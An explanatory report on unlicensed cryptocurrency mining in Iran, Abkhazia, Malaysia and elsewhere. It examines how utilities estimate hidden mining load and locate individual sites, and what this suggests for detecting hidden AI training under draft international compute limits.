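# Unlicensed cryptocurrency mining and what it shows about finding hidden AI training

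## What unlicensed mining is and why it is compared with hidden AI training

Cryptocurrency mining means using computers to earn newly issued digital coins, mainly Bitcoin, by guessing answers to a numerical puzzle until one is correct. It uses a lot of electricity, which is partly why some governments license, restrict or ban it. Unlicensed mining is mining without a legally required permit, with stolen electricity, or in breach of a ban. It has continued for years in Iran, Kazakhstan, Abkhazia, Venezuela and Malaysia despite raids and seizures, sometimes with help from officials who should have stopped it.

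AI policy researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI systems. Inspectors under such an agreement would have to look for hidden computers, as police and power companies have been doing with unlicensed mines. How much of their experience applies to finding hidden AI training is an open question, and the answer depends on the details of what a mine does.

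### How a rig earns money

Bitcoin records transactions in a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows one batch, or block, at a time. The first miner to find a number that passes a test adds the next block and collects a reward in new coins. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes the test. The miner combines the block's data with a trial number and runs both through a hash function, a formula that turns its input into an unpredictable string of characters. The miner wins if the string starts with enough zeros, and otherwise tries another number. Checking a winning number takes a single calculation, but nobody knows a shortcut for finding one, so miners can win more often only by guessing faster. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate.

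The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. Each block has carried 3.125 new bitcoins since April 2024, when the reward halved, as it does roughly every four years. Miners worldwide therefore share about 450 new bitcoins a day, worth some $32 million at the price of early March 2026, plus transaction fees. A miner with a thousandth of the world's hashrate can expect about a thousandth of the coins, and less once competitors add machines, because extra machines do not increase the total.

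A mining rig is a computer built around chips that are useful only for computing hashes. Rigs run day and night because each guess has the same chance of winning at any hour, and an idle rig earns nothing while newer machines elsewhere push up the difficulty and shorten its useful life. Legal miners sometimes have reasons to switch off. For example, some American states let them join programmes that reward large electricity users for cutting their load at busy hours, but hidden miners cannot join these programmes.

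A rig can also work alone, because no guess depends on the result of any other. It needs only the data of the current block and a way to send back the rare successful guess. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its guesses and shares the rewards, so that they earn a steady income instead of each waiting for a large but very unlikely reward. The rig and the pool exchange only short messages, which a slow internet connection can carry. The rig does need that connection, though. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, power engineers found about 900 rigs by having internet providers cut the service briefly and measuring how far the electricity load fell, according to Digital Watch's *Russian power firms find new way to spot illegal crypto miners*.

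A miner who splits a hundred rigs among twenty houses loses almost no output. After China banned mining in 2021, a miner named Lee told Forkast, a trade news site, that he had moved his machines from large farms to the countryside and put only a few in each household. Coins from those houses sell for the same price as any others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) gives mining as the most prominent case of computing whose output others can authenticate quickly and with near-certainty. Buyers therefore don't need to know where a machine stood or who paid for its power.

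### Kilowatts, kilowatt-hours and cheap power

Press reports on mining often confuse kilowatts with kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt (kW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity, while a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a unit of energy, the total amount used over time. A mining rig that draws 3.3 kW uses 3.3 kWh in an hour, 79 kWh in a day and about 29,000 kWh in a year.

Power determines whether the local transformer overloads, and energy determines the size of the bill or the theft. Digital Watch described the Dagestan rigs as using 3.2 megawatts (3,200 kW), "enough energy for 1,500 homes", but megawatts measure power, not energy. The figure implies that each rig drew about 3.6 kW, which is plausible for a modern machine with its fans. The total electricity the miners used also depends on how long the rigs had been running. A full year at that power would use about 28 million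 kWh.

Whether a mining rig makes money depends heavily on the price of its electricity. For example, a 3.3 kW rig that earns $6 a day uses 79 kWh, so its owner breaks even on electricity at about 7.6 cents per kWh. At 10 cents the rig loses nearly $2 a day. At a subsidised 2 cents it makes $4.40 a day after electricity, and on stolen power it makes the full $6. If the mining reward halves while the coin's price and the number of competitors stay the same, the break-even price drops to 3.8 cents, and an owner who was paying 5 cents has to stop or find cheaper power.

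Where a government holds down the price of electricity for households or farms, anyone with a socket can mine cryptocurrency at that price and sell it on a world market. Halvings push miners further towards cheap or stolen power. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, says in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) that after a halving, "mining only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen". That is too strong as a general rule, because much mining takes place where it is legal. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 survey, covering miners with about 48% of Bitcoin's hashrate, in which three quarters of the reported power consumption was in the United States, where mining is a legal industry. The true share is probably lower, since miners on stolen power presumably do not fill in surveys.

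### Four different offences

Reports about "illegal mining" run together four things that a miner may be doing wrong.

- **Stealing electricity**: bypassing the meter, tampering with it, or tapping the line before it.
- **Mining without a licence** where the law requires one, even if the miner pays every bill.
- **Buying power meant for other users**, for instance running rigs in a house or a greenhouse on the tariff for homes or farms.
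- **Mining under a ban**, when no licence is available and any working rig breaks the rule.

One site can involve several of these offences at once, and the mix varies by country. Iran and Kazakhstan both restrict mining because of concerns about the reliability of the power supply, according to the Congressional Research Service, but their rules do not forbid the same things.

Iran has licensed mines since 2019 and charges them more for power than it charges ordinary users. The typical offender there mines without a licence and uses power at rates meant for other users. Temporary bans during power shortages have at times applied to licensed mines too.

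A 2023 law in Kazakhstan requires miners to have a licence and restricts the electricity they may buy. The usual offence is grey mining, in which the owner runs unregistered rigs, or runs rigs on electricity they have no right to, but is not completely hidden from officials.

Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, has banned cryptocurrency mining since the end of 2020. Every working rig there breaks the ban, and many also run on household electricity, which is very cheap.

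Venezuela issued mining licences from 2020, then ordered mining farms off the national grid in May 2024, so the main offence changed from mining without a licence to mining despite a ban.

Malaysia does not ban mining itself, but its police pursue miners who steal electricity. In November 2025, the national utility told parliament that it had detected 13,827 premises suspected of illegal mining, DW reported.

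The distinction affects what we can conclude from each case. Qiang Tang, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told DW that the real problem in Southeast Asia was the theft and that attention should go to securing the power supply. A Malaysian miner who paid the bill would have little reason to hide, so those thousands of premises are evidence about people concealing theft. An Abkhaz miner has to conceal the rigs even when paying for all the electricity they use. The offences also leave different traces. Stolen power shows up as non-technical loss, which is electricity that the utility delivered but never billed. A miner who pays the household tariff through a working meter causes no such loss, and the only trace in the utility's accounts is a suspiciously large bill.

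### AI training and the limits that drafts propose

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training produces the model by running huge quantities of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its output. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to do many of these operations at once. Computing capacity is commonly measured against the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whichever chips supply it.

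People who want to limit AI development mostly focus on computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons for this. Advanced AI requires computing power, and because computing power is physical, outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it, which is hard to do with data or algorithms.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the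 limit. To make these thresholds enforceable, governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility open to inspectors. The definition of such a cluster now has a second limit, 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this makes it harder to evade the rules by training a model across many small clusters, each below the reporting line. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

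The smallest cluster that would need registering, 16 H100s, uses only about as much power as five to seven mining rigs. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1 to 1.5 kW with its share of the server, networking and cooling. The cluster costs much more than the rigs, around $500,000 in 2025. It is also of little use for breaking the main prohibition. Scher and colleagues calculate that, working in an 8-bit format at half its theoretical speed, it would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. They set the registration threshold that low to leave a margin.

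Other drafts set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four of them. In their proposal for a global "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues and, separately, Anthony Aguirre would forbid it above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table below converts these limits into amounts of hardware. It scales up the calculation of Scher and colleagues to a 90-day run and uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

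| Draft agreement | Training forbidden above | H100s to reach the limit in 90 days | Power drawn | Mining rigs (3.3 kW) with the same draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 130 | 0.13 MW | about 40 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,300 | 1.3 MW | about 400 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 130,000 | 130 MW | about 40,000 |

These numbers are rough, and a real cluster would probably need more chips, since large groups of chips rarely run at half speed for months without trouble. Still, a "hidden AI site" could mean a load that fits in a shop or one that needs its own high-voltage line, depending on where negotiators set the limit.

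### The comparison as a question

Cryptocurrency mining and AI training both use electricity to produce something valuable, and both can take place in buildings that look ordinary from the street. Since unlicensed mining has survived, would hidden AI training survive too?

Unlicensed mining may indicate how hard it would be to find hidden AI training. China has a capable police force and state-owned grid companies, yet within months of banning mining outright it was back to about 21% of Bitcoin's hashrate, according to figures Cambridge Judge Business School published in 2022. Some of the detection tools are also the same. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests monitoring energy use to find unauthorised data centres, because computing and electricity consumption rise together. Utilities have looked for miners this way for years. Koopmanschap and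 Barten add that mining sites complicate the search, because they are among the steady, round-the-clock loads that an inspector could mistake for an AI site.

One argument against the comparison is that the hardware differs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips from the factory to trying to detect secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. If this worked, an evader would run short of chips before anyone had to search for a building. Training chips, unlike mining rigs, must also exchange data constantly, which makes them harder to spread across small sites such as farmhouses.

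Survival also means different things in the two cases. Unlicensed mining can lose a thousand sites in a year and survive as a trade, because each rig makes money from its first day and can keep running when others are seized. A forbidden training run succeeds only if enough chips keep working together until it is finished. An inspector therefore needs to know how long a single mining site of a given size lasts before somebody finds it and is willing to act, which can't be worked out from the number of mines in a country. Under the strictest of the drafts, a hidden training site would draw as much power as 40 mining rigs and would have to last about three months.

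## Estimating how much unlicensed mining a country hosts

Power companies and researchers estimate the number of hidden mining rigs in a country from growth in electricity demand, electricity that nobody paid for, miners' internet addresses, and the fall in load when something interrupts mining. Iran is the best place to compare these methods, because its officials have published many estimates and the highest is about twice the lowest.

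### Growth in demand that nothing else explains

The simplest method estimates electricity demand from weather, population and industry, subtracts that estimate from actual demand, and attributes the rest to mining. One June, demand in Iran passed 64,000 MW, 9,800 MW more than a year earlier, although industry was using less. Officials blamed summer heat and illegal mining. The London-based broadcaster Iran International noted in *Iran's New Record High Electricity Consumption Hard To Explain* that June heatwaves are not new in Iran.

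Mining can't account for most of the jump either. Using 9,800 MW would take about 3 million rigs at 3.3 kW each, which is more than three times the highest count any Iranian official has given.

Load at night is more informative, because rigs keep running when shops and factories close. According to *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر*, a report in the Tehran daily Kayhan, consumption between 1 and 6 a.m. has grown by more than 10%, and much of the growth is thought to be hidden mining. But the amount of mining this implies also seems too large. Iranian demand reached 77,000 MW in August 2025, according to S&P Global's *Iran halts power exports to Iraq due to high domestic demand* (2025). If the night load is only half of that, 10% of it is nearly 4,000 MW, about twice the official estimate for all unlicensed mining. Air conditioners on hot nights could account for a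 good part of the growth.

A mild month such as April would make a better test, because few people heat or cool their homes then. Hadi Sefidmou runs the programme against unlicensed mining at Tavanir, Iran's state power company. He said in Kayhan's *«استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز» عامل ۳۰ درصد از ناترازی برق کشور* that miners use the same amount of power in hot and cold seasons. If so, they should add as much to the night load in April as in July.

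### Electricity that nobody paid for

The second method uses non-technical loss, which is the electricity a utility supplies but neither bills for nor expects to lose as heat in the wires. To estimate mining from this, the utility has to know its heat losses accurately and be able to tell miners from other people who steal power.

This method suits Iran better now than it did a few years ago. Sefidmou described the change to Abshenas (2026), in *ماینرهای غیرمجاز در ایران معادل 3 نیروگاه اتمی برق مصرف میکنند*. At first, miners ran their rigs through the meter, and Tavanir's staff visited when consumption jumped. The miners then switched to stealing power, so their use no longer appeared on a bill. Sefidmou says over 90% of unlicensed miners now use unauthorised power.

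If he is right, and they draw the 2,000 MW that he estimates, Tavanir should be missing payment for about 16 billion kWh a year. Its loss statistics could confirm or refute that, but they would not separate mining from other unmetered use, such as a family bypassing the meter to run an air conditioner. Transformer metering can trace a loss to a group of customers, but somebody then has to find out what those customers are running.

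### Where miners connect from

The best-known maps of mining come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a university research centre. The maps use data from mining pools, which can see the internet address of each miner who connects. According to CCAF's *Methodology*, each participating pool adds up its hashrate by country and shares only the totals. CCAF then combines these totals and scales the result up to the whole Bitcoin network.

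CCAF lists three assumptions behind this:

- A miner's internet address shows where the machines are.
- The participating pools are representative of all pools.
- Where only some pools break a country down by region, their breakdown holds for the whole country.

The sample covered between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, mostly through pools that once had their headquarters in China. The data end in January 2022, so the map doesn't cover Iran in 2025 or 2026.

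The first assumption is the weakest because miners can use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere, so the pool sees the server's address instead of theirs. CCAF's data showed high shares of hashrate in Germany and Ireland, though it knew of no meaningful mining there. One pool's data also showed so much mining in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that the researchers spread it across other provinces.

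After the 2021 ban, China's reported share of global mining fell to practically zero in July and August, then rose to over 20% in September. CCAF took this as strong evidence of underground mining, but doubted that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. Many rigs probably never stopped, and their owners hid their addresses until the initial shock had passed. If so, the rebound was partly an artefact of this concealment, and the ban initially stopped less mining than the map showed.

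CCAF argues that VPNs usually distort the map only moderately, because the longer route delays a miner's messages and costs the miner some income. This reasoning fits a legal miner in Texas, but an Iranian miner with illegal rigs, in a country under sanctions, has much stronger reasons to accept the delay.

Luxor, an American company that sells services to miners, publishes newer country estimates. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) reports that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 exahashes per second (EH/s) to about 2 after American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026. One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Even at its peak, Philpot writes, Iran had less than about 1% of the world's total. He doesn't explain how Luxor locates the machines. When Pakistan's figure rose thirteenfold in a single quarter, he acknowledged that Luxor might have started counting mines it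 had previously missed.

### The internet shutdown of 2025

The fourth method is to measure how far the load falls when mining stops. Iran got an accidental test in June 2025, when the internet went down during the war with Israel. Mohammad Allahdad, then a deputy head of Tavanir, said load data showed a reduction of "up to 2,400 megawatts" on the days without internet, according to Energy Press' *What percentage of the world's mining is related to Iran*. Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal rigs switching off, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025).

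Iran cuts off its licensed mines during the summer peak, from late May to late September, so the rigs that stopped in June should nearly all have been unlicensed.

But the method assumes that nothing else changed, and the shutdown came during a war, when offices and factories close and people leave the cities. A shutdown also idles other equipment that needs the internet. The fall was only 3 to 4% of a national load of around 70,000 MW, and a few cooler days could cause a fall of that size. The words "up to" also suggest that Allahdad picked the largest fall. In July he gave a lower figure for mining of nearly 2,000 MW.

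The Dagestan engineers did this better by deliberately cutting the service for a short time. Iran could do the same in one district at a time, at the same hour on several days, and compare each district with its neighbours.

The shutdown may also have lowered Bitcoin's global hashrate. News reports said it had dropped by between 5% and 12%, and Allahdad thought 12% was very large. Analysts infer the hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear. Miners find about 144 blocks a day, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 12, or 8%, so a 5% fall on a single day is very weak evidence that miners switched off. Averaging over two weeks reduces this random variation to about 2%, but miners in other countries may also have switched off during that time. Some did so in Texas during a storm in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced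 Power During Storm* (2026).

### Why Iran's counts disagree

The figure of 427,000 rigs comes from Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of the Tehran Province Electricity Distribution Company, who cited official statistics. According to the Iranian news agency WANA, he said the rigs draw more than 1,400 MW around the clock and over 95% of them use unauthorised connections. That power draw works out to about 3.3 kW per rig, which is plausible for a modern machine.

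Other counts are higher. Tavanir had seized 240,000 rigs by February 2025, and estimates suggested that three times as many were still running, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). The newest official count, from 2026, is "more than 500,000", which Sefidmou gave in ILNA's *برنامه برای شناسایی بیش از ۵۰۰ هزار ماینر غیرمجاز*. He estimated that each rig uses 2,650 kWh a month, or about 3.6 kW on average. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Santraller vurulunca İran 50 milyar TL kar eden gizli para makinesinin tuşuna* reported about 700,000 rigs but a total draw of only 1,000 MW, without citing a study.

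| Estimate | Active rigs | Load | Load per rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, bne IntelliNews | about 720,000 | about 2,400 MW, at the average for seized rigs | 3.3 kW |
| July 2025, Tavanir in Iran International | over 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |
| Beklou in WANA | 427,000 | over 1,400 MW | 3.3 kW |
| 2026, Sefidmou in ILNA | over 500,000 | about 1,800 MW, from monthly use | 3.6 kW |
| 2026, Sefidmou in Kayhan | no count | over 2,000 MW | – |
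| 2026, Sözcü | about 700,000 | about 1,000 MW | 1.4 kW |

The likeliest explanation is that officials start from a load and divide it by whatever they think a rig draws.

Tavanir's seizure figures support the same conclusion. In ILNA's *برق مشترکان بدهکارِ استفادهکننده از برق غیرمجاز قطع میشود*, Sefidmou gave a total of 291,108 seized rigs with a combined draw of 1,018 MW. Multiplying 291,108 by 3.5 kW gives 1,018.9 MW, so the combined draw appears to have been calculated from an assumed 3.5 kW per rig rather than measured.

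Beklou's figures for Tehran province look more like a total for real machines. The 1,465 rigs seized there drew 3,359 kW, or 2.3 kW each. If that were the national average, his 427,000 rigs would draw about 980 MW, not 1,400, and it would take about 610,000 rigs to draw 1,400 MW. Sefidmou has said that rigs draw between 2 and 3.5 kW, so a 2,000 MW load could come from 570,000 to a million rigs.

The load is therefore the better number to argue about, but estimates of it also vary. Allahdad gave nearly 2,000 MW in July 2025. Sefidmou gave 1,400 MW in January 2026 and over 2,000 MW later that year, based on information he called "relatively accurate". A change of method seems at least as likely to explain his higher figure as mining growing by half within months of a war.

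Luxor's estimate is much harder to reconcile with the official ones. The Antminer S19, a common model that draws about 3.3 kW, makes about 95 trillion guesses a second. A fleet of 427,000 would make about 40 quintillion guesses a second (40 EH/s), more than four times Luxor's figure for Iran before the strikes. That rate is close to Paraguay's total, which Philpot ranks fourth in the world, so it is consistent with Beklou's statement that Iran was the fourth-largest mining country.

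Older machines would narrow the gap. The Antminer S9, from 2016, makes about 14 trillion guesses a second on 1.4 kW. A 1,400 MW load of S9s would produce only 14 EH/s, but it would take a million rigs. Sözcü's numbers fit the S9 and Luxor's estimate quite well, since 700,000 S9s would produce about 10 EH/s, though this may be a coincidence. Any estimate of Bitcoin's hashrate would also leave out rigs that mine other coins.

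Some of the confusion comes from simple errors. Allahdad said that a 3.5 kW rig uses about 25 kWh a day, but it uses 84. In the same speech, he valued the rig's daily electricity at $8, at 10 cents per kWh, which is about right for 84 kWh. Sefidmou said in 2025 that mining one bitcoin on older machines takes as much electricity as 440 households use in a year. By December 2026, a member of parliament was saying that mining equipment uses as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran, according to Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). For a single rig, that would be more than 40 times the true figure.

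Iran's official estimates of mining load differ by as much as 1,000 MW. Even a training run at the loosest of the draft AI limits would draw only about 130 MW, so it could go undetected in a national estimate with similar error.

### Abkhazia's 40 megawatts

Abkhazia is small enough for mining to stand out. In late 2024 its energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, said that a "stress test" by the power company Chernomorenergo had shown miners using 40 to 45 MW (Alper, *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’*). That is enough to run roughly 12,000 to 14,000 rigs at 3.3 kW each. Nanba also said that no large farms were still operating.

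The head of Chernomorenergo put mining's electricity use at 350 million kWh, according to the Caucasus news site JAMnews. If that is an annual figure, it equals a steady load of 40 MW, which agrees well with the stress test.

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, though, because the same company, Chernomorenergo, ran the test and supplied the annual figure. It may have just multiplied 40 MW by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 350.4 million kWh. The agreement does show that the officials used units consistently, which some of the Iranian statements do not, but a second measurement would have to come from another source, such as the company's billing losses.

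### Are miners to blame for the blackouts?

Critics of these estimates say that officials blame miners for shortages caused by underinvestment, drought or lack of fuel. Power companies have an interest in blaming thieves, and the officials who publish Iran's figures also run the campaign against mining.

There is plenty of evidence for other causes. During the blackouts of 2021, Iran could supply at most 56,000 MW while demand exceeded 66,000 MW. A report by the Iranian parliament's Energy Commission, *گزارش كميسيون انرژي به مجلس شوراي اسلامي درخصوص خاموشي هاي اخير* (2021), attributed the imbalance to rising consumption and a failure to develop generation. In August 2025 the daily Farhikhtegan (2025) wrote that experts agreed the problem was long-standing and blamed it mainly on faulty policy. Scheduled outages returned in November 2026 amid shortages of fuel and natural gas, according to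 The Yeshiva World's *POWER CRISIS*.

By the officials' figures, mining also accounts for less than a third of the shortage. If 2,000 MW of mining is 20% of the deficit, the deficit is 10,000 MW, and shutting down every rig would still leave 8,000 MW. In 2026 Sefidmou raised the estimated share to between 20% and 30%. With the load still around 2,000 MW, this implies a deficit of between 6,700 and 10,000 MW. Mining's share can rise because the shortage has shrunk, and Allahdad said that supply was better in 2026 than in earlier years.

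Allahdad also said that 2,000 MW was about 5% of Iran's electricity consumption. That is correct if consumption averages 40,000 MW, which is possible over a whole year, but at the summer peak of 77,000 MW the share is under 3%.

Still, 2,000 MW matters when the shortage is at its worst. In 2021 the government covered roughly half of the deficit by restricting industry, and the blackouts amounted to between 4,000 and 6,000 MW. Removing 2,000 MW of mining would have cut the blackouts by a third to a half. On a day when the grid is short by less than 2,000 MW, removing that much mining would prevent blackouts entirely.

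In Abkhazia, the utility blamed mining for more than half of the electricity deficit. JAMnews also reported critically low water at the Inguri hydropower plant and a lack of money to buy electricity from Russia. Its editor, Inal Khashig, argued that that year's spending on Russian power could have restored at least one of three disused hydropower plants. These explanations are compatible, because a region with enough water and working plants could have supplied 40 MW for mining without cutting anybody off.

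Several kinds of records could separate the causes. Reservoir levels and each power station's output and fuel deliveries would show how much supply had fallen. Night load in mild months, corrected for temperature, would show how much constant demand had been added. Raids allow a more direct test. If police remove a megawatt of rigs, the load on the line that supplied them should drop by a megawatt and stay down, and the utility can check whether outages there become less frequent.

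The events of 2026 could have settled part of the argument about Iran, but Luxor and Sefidmou differ on how much mining continued. According to Luxor, most Iranian mining had stopped by the spring and stayed off through the summer, so few miners would have been on the grid during the November outages unless mining recovered quickly in the autumn. If over 2,000 MW of rigs kept running after the strikes, as Sefidmou says, mining may have made those outages considerably worse.

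## Finding individual mining sites

Police cannot use a national estimate of mining to work out which building to search. In Malaysia, police and Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the state-owned power company, look for mines together, and officials have explained much of their method in parliament and to the press. They search for stolen electricity because Malaysia does not ban mining itself.

Investigators can find mining sites quickly. In July 2026, police in the southern state of Johor raided three houses and a shophouse, seized 71 rigs and arrested three men, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). For about a month, the miners had been taking electricity before it reached TNB's meters. Police said only that they and TNB had gathered intelligence, but other cases show where such intelligence comes from.

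### A gap at the transformer

A local transformer lowers the voltage for a group of homes and shops. If it has its own meter, the utility can compare the energy going in with the total on its customers' meters. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, write the comparison as

e = E − Σx

where E is the energy the transformer's meter records over some period, Σx is the sum of the customers' readings for the same period, and e is the energy that no customer's meter recorded. The formula leaves out heat lost in the wires, which a utility has to subtract before it suspects anybody.

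Here is an example with invented numbers, for a transformer with 80 customers over a 30-day month:

| Item | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Energy entering the transformer | 100,000 |
| Total on the 80 customers' meters | 67,000 |
| Street lights without a meter (estimate) | 1,500 |
| Normal loss in the wires (estimate) | 3,000 |
| Remaining gap | 28,500 |

A gap of 28,500 kWh over 720 hours is a steady 39.6 kW, which is what twelve rigs of 3.3 kW would draw.

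*EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) lists theft, lawful use that the utility failed to record, and errors in the utility's estimates for unmetered equipment, such as street lights and advertising displays, as possible causes. Hourly readings help to distinguish them. Street lights go off at dawn, and a family that bypasses its meter to run an air conditioner uses more power on hot evenings, but mining rigs draw the same 39.6 kW at four in the morning as at noon.

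The method works badly for very small mines, because one rig would add 2,376 kWh to the gap and the estimate of wire loss could easily be wrong by that much. The method also needs meters on the transformers. TNB was still piloting these meters in November 2025, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025).

Even a clear gap only narrows the search to 80 customers. Zheng and colleagues propose checking whose recorded use rises and falls with the gap. That should catch a customer who has tampered with a meter so that it records half the true amount, because the missing half rises and falls with the recorded half. The check is much less useful against mining rigs that bypass the meter, because the amount they add to the gap is constant and so doesn't match changes in any customer's readings. Inspectors then know roughly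 how much power is missing but have to find the address another way.

### Smart meters and false alarms

Smart meters send frequent readings to the utility, which can look for tampering or a sudden change in use. TNB had installed 5.56 million of them in Peninsular Malaysia by 2025. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament that TNB had detected 5,133 cases involving smart-meter users between 2021 and 2025, according to Borneo Post's *DTM, smart meters help uncover more electricity theft* (2026). Losses totalled RM41 million (Malaysian ringgit), or about RM8,000 a case. TNB's average loss for a mining site is about forty times larger, so many of these cases were probably small thefts with no connection to mining.

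Smart meters may miss the larger mines because the mines' power bypasses them. *Bitcoin miners rack up RM3.2m electricity bill with TNB* (Ker, 2019) describes a site in Kuantan that was drawing 1,500 amperes while its meter showed 3. The metered current supplied one lamp and a fan. At 240 volts, 1,500 amperes is 360 kW, enough for about 110 rigs. The meter was working correctly, and a smart meter would also have recorded only 3 amperes.

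Detection methods also flag honest customers. Research on theft detection is a poor guide to how often this happens, because few utilities have good records of which customers really stole. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested their method on Irish household data with simulated theft added. False-alarm rates from such a test depend on the researchers' assumptions about how thieves behave. Methods also fail in different ways. For example, software that groups customers by the shape of their daily use misses thieves whose altered readings still look normal.

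When thieves are rare, even an alarm with a small error rate can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 of TNB's 5.56 million smart-meter customers are stealing, and that an alarm catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Inspectors would get 1,800 correct alarms and about 55,600 false ones, so they would visit about 32 addresses for every thief they found. If they used the same alarm only on the 80 customers behind a transformer with a large gap, it would wrongly flag about one.

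Someone also has to act on the alarm. In *Government should ensure TNB acts within hours to combat electricity theft*, a statement from the Democratic Action Party, a politician complained that a landlord had received a RM1.1 million bill for a tenant's mining. The politician argued that TNB had real-time data from its smart meters and should respond within hours of an unusual rise. A faster response would help only where the meter records the rise.

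### From a street to a building

TNB keeps a database of property owners and tenants whom it suspects of stealing power for mining, and uses it to choose premises to inspect. The database can link a new address to an earlier case, but a name in it is weak evidence of guilt. In January 2025, 45 owners and businesses faced RM8.5 million in charges after tenants allegedly stole their identities, according to The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms*. Tenants can also leave little information to record. One Kuantan landlord, Mah Soon Hin, said he met his tenant once and then received the rent through a cash deposit machine, according to Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000*.

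Investigators use drones with thermal cameras to look for unusually warm buildings. A rig turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the twelve rigs in the example would give off about as much heat as 26 electric heaters of 1.5 kW, day and night. Bakeries, laundries and large air conditioners also give off a lot of heat, and a roof can stay warm for hours after a sunny day. An empty shop that is still hot before dawn is more suspicious. Miners have responded with heat shields, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*.

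On the ground, police carry handheld sensors that pick up irregular power use. The Star doesn't explain how they work, but electricians commonly measure the current in a cable by clamping a sensor around it that detects the cable's magnetic field. A large current proves only that the building uses a lot of power, but a difference between that current and the one on the meter is evidence of theft, as in Kuantan. Inspectors also have to find the right cable. At a house in the state of Melaka, miners had hidden theirs behind curtain fabric, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

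### Neighbours and paid informers

Mining rigs have loud fans, and residents complain about the noise. Some callers have reported strange bird noises, and officers found that miners were playing nature recordings to mask the machines. Bird recordings are an ambiguous clue in Malaysia, because swiftlet farmers also play them to attract birds whose nests they sell.

Neighbours also notice when their own power fails. The Melaka house disrupted the supply to three nearby homes. In the northern state of Perlis, reports of power cuts led police to seven premises with 259 rigs on 31 December 2025, according to Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026). However, old transformers and heatwaves can also cause power cuts, and a mine won't cause them if it stays within the local transformer's capacity.

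Complaints account for a minority of Malaysia's cases. TNB counted 1,699 complaints about mining between 2020 and 2024, or about 340 a year, which The Star misreported as 340 a month. TNB detected an average of 2,303 mining-related thefts a year in the same period, so even if every complaint had led to a different mine, complaints would explain only about 15% of the thefts.

Iran has paid for tip-offs since 2019, when it offered informers up to 20% of the damages it recovered, according to The Block's *Iran announces power tariffs for crypto miners* (2019). In 2021 Tavanir doubled its maximum reward to 200 million rials, then worth $873, or 7.5 times the minimum monthly wage. TechCentral, a South African news site, called informers a key source of intelligence in that year's crackdown. By August 2024 Iran was offering one million tomans, about $20, per machine, according to Iran International's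 *Iran offers bounties to stop crypto mining amid severe power shortage*. That December the energy minister promised a "considerable" prize but would not disclose the amount, Iran International reported.

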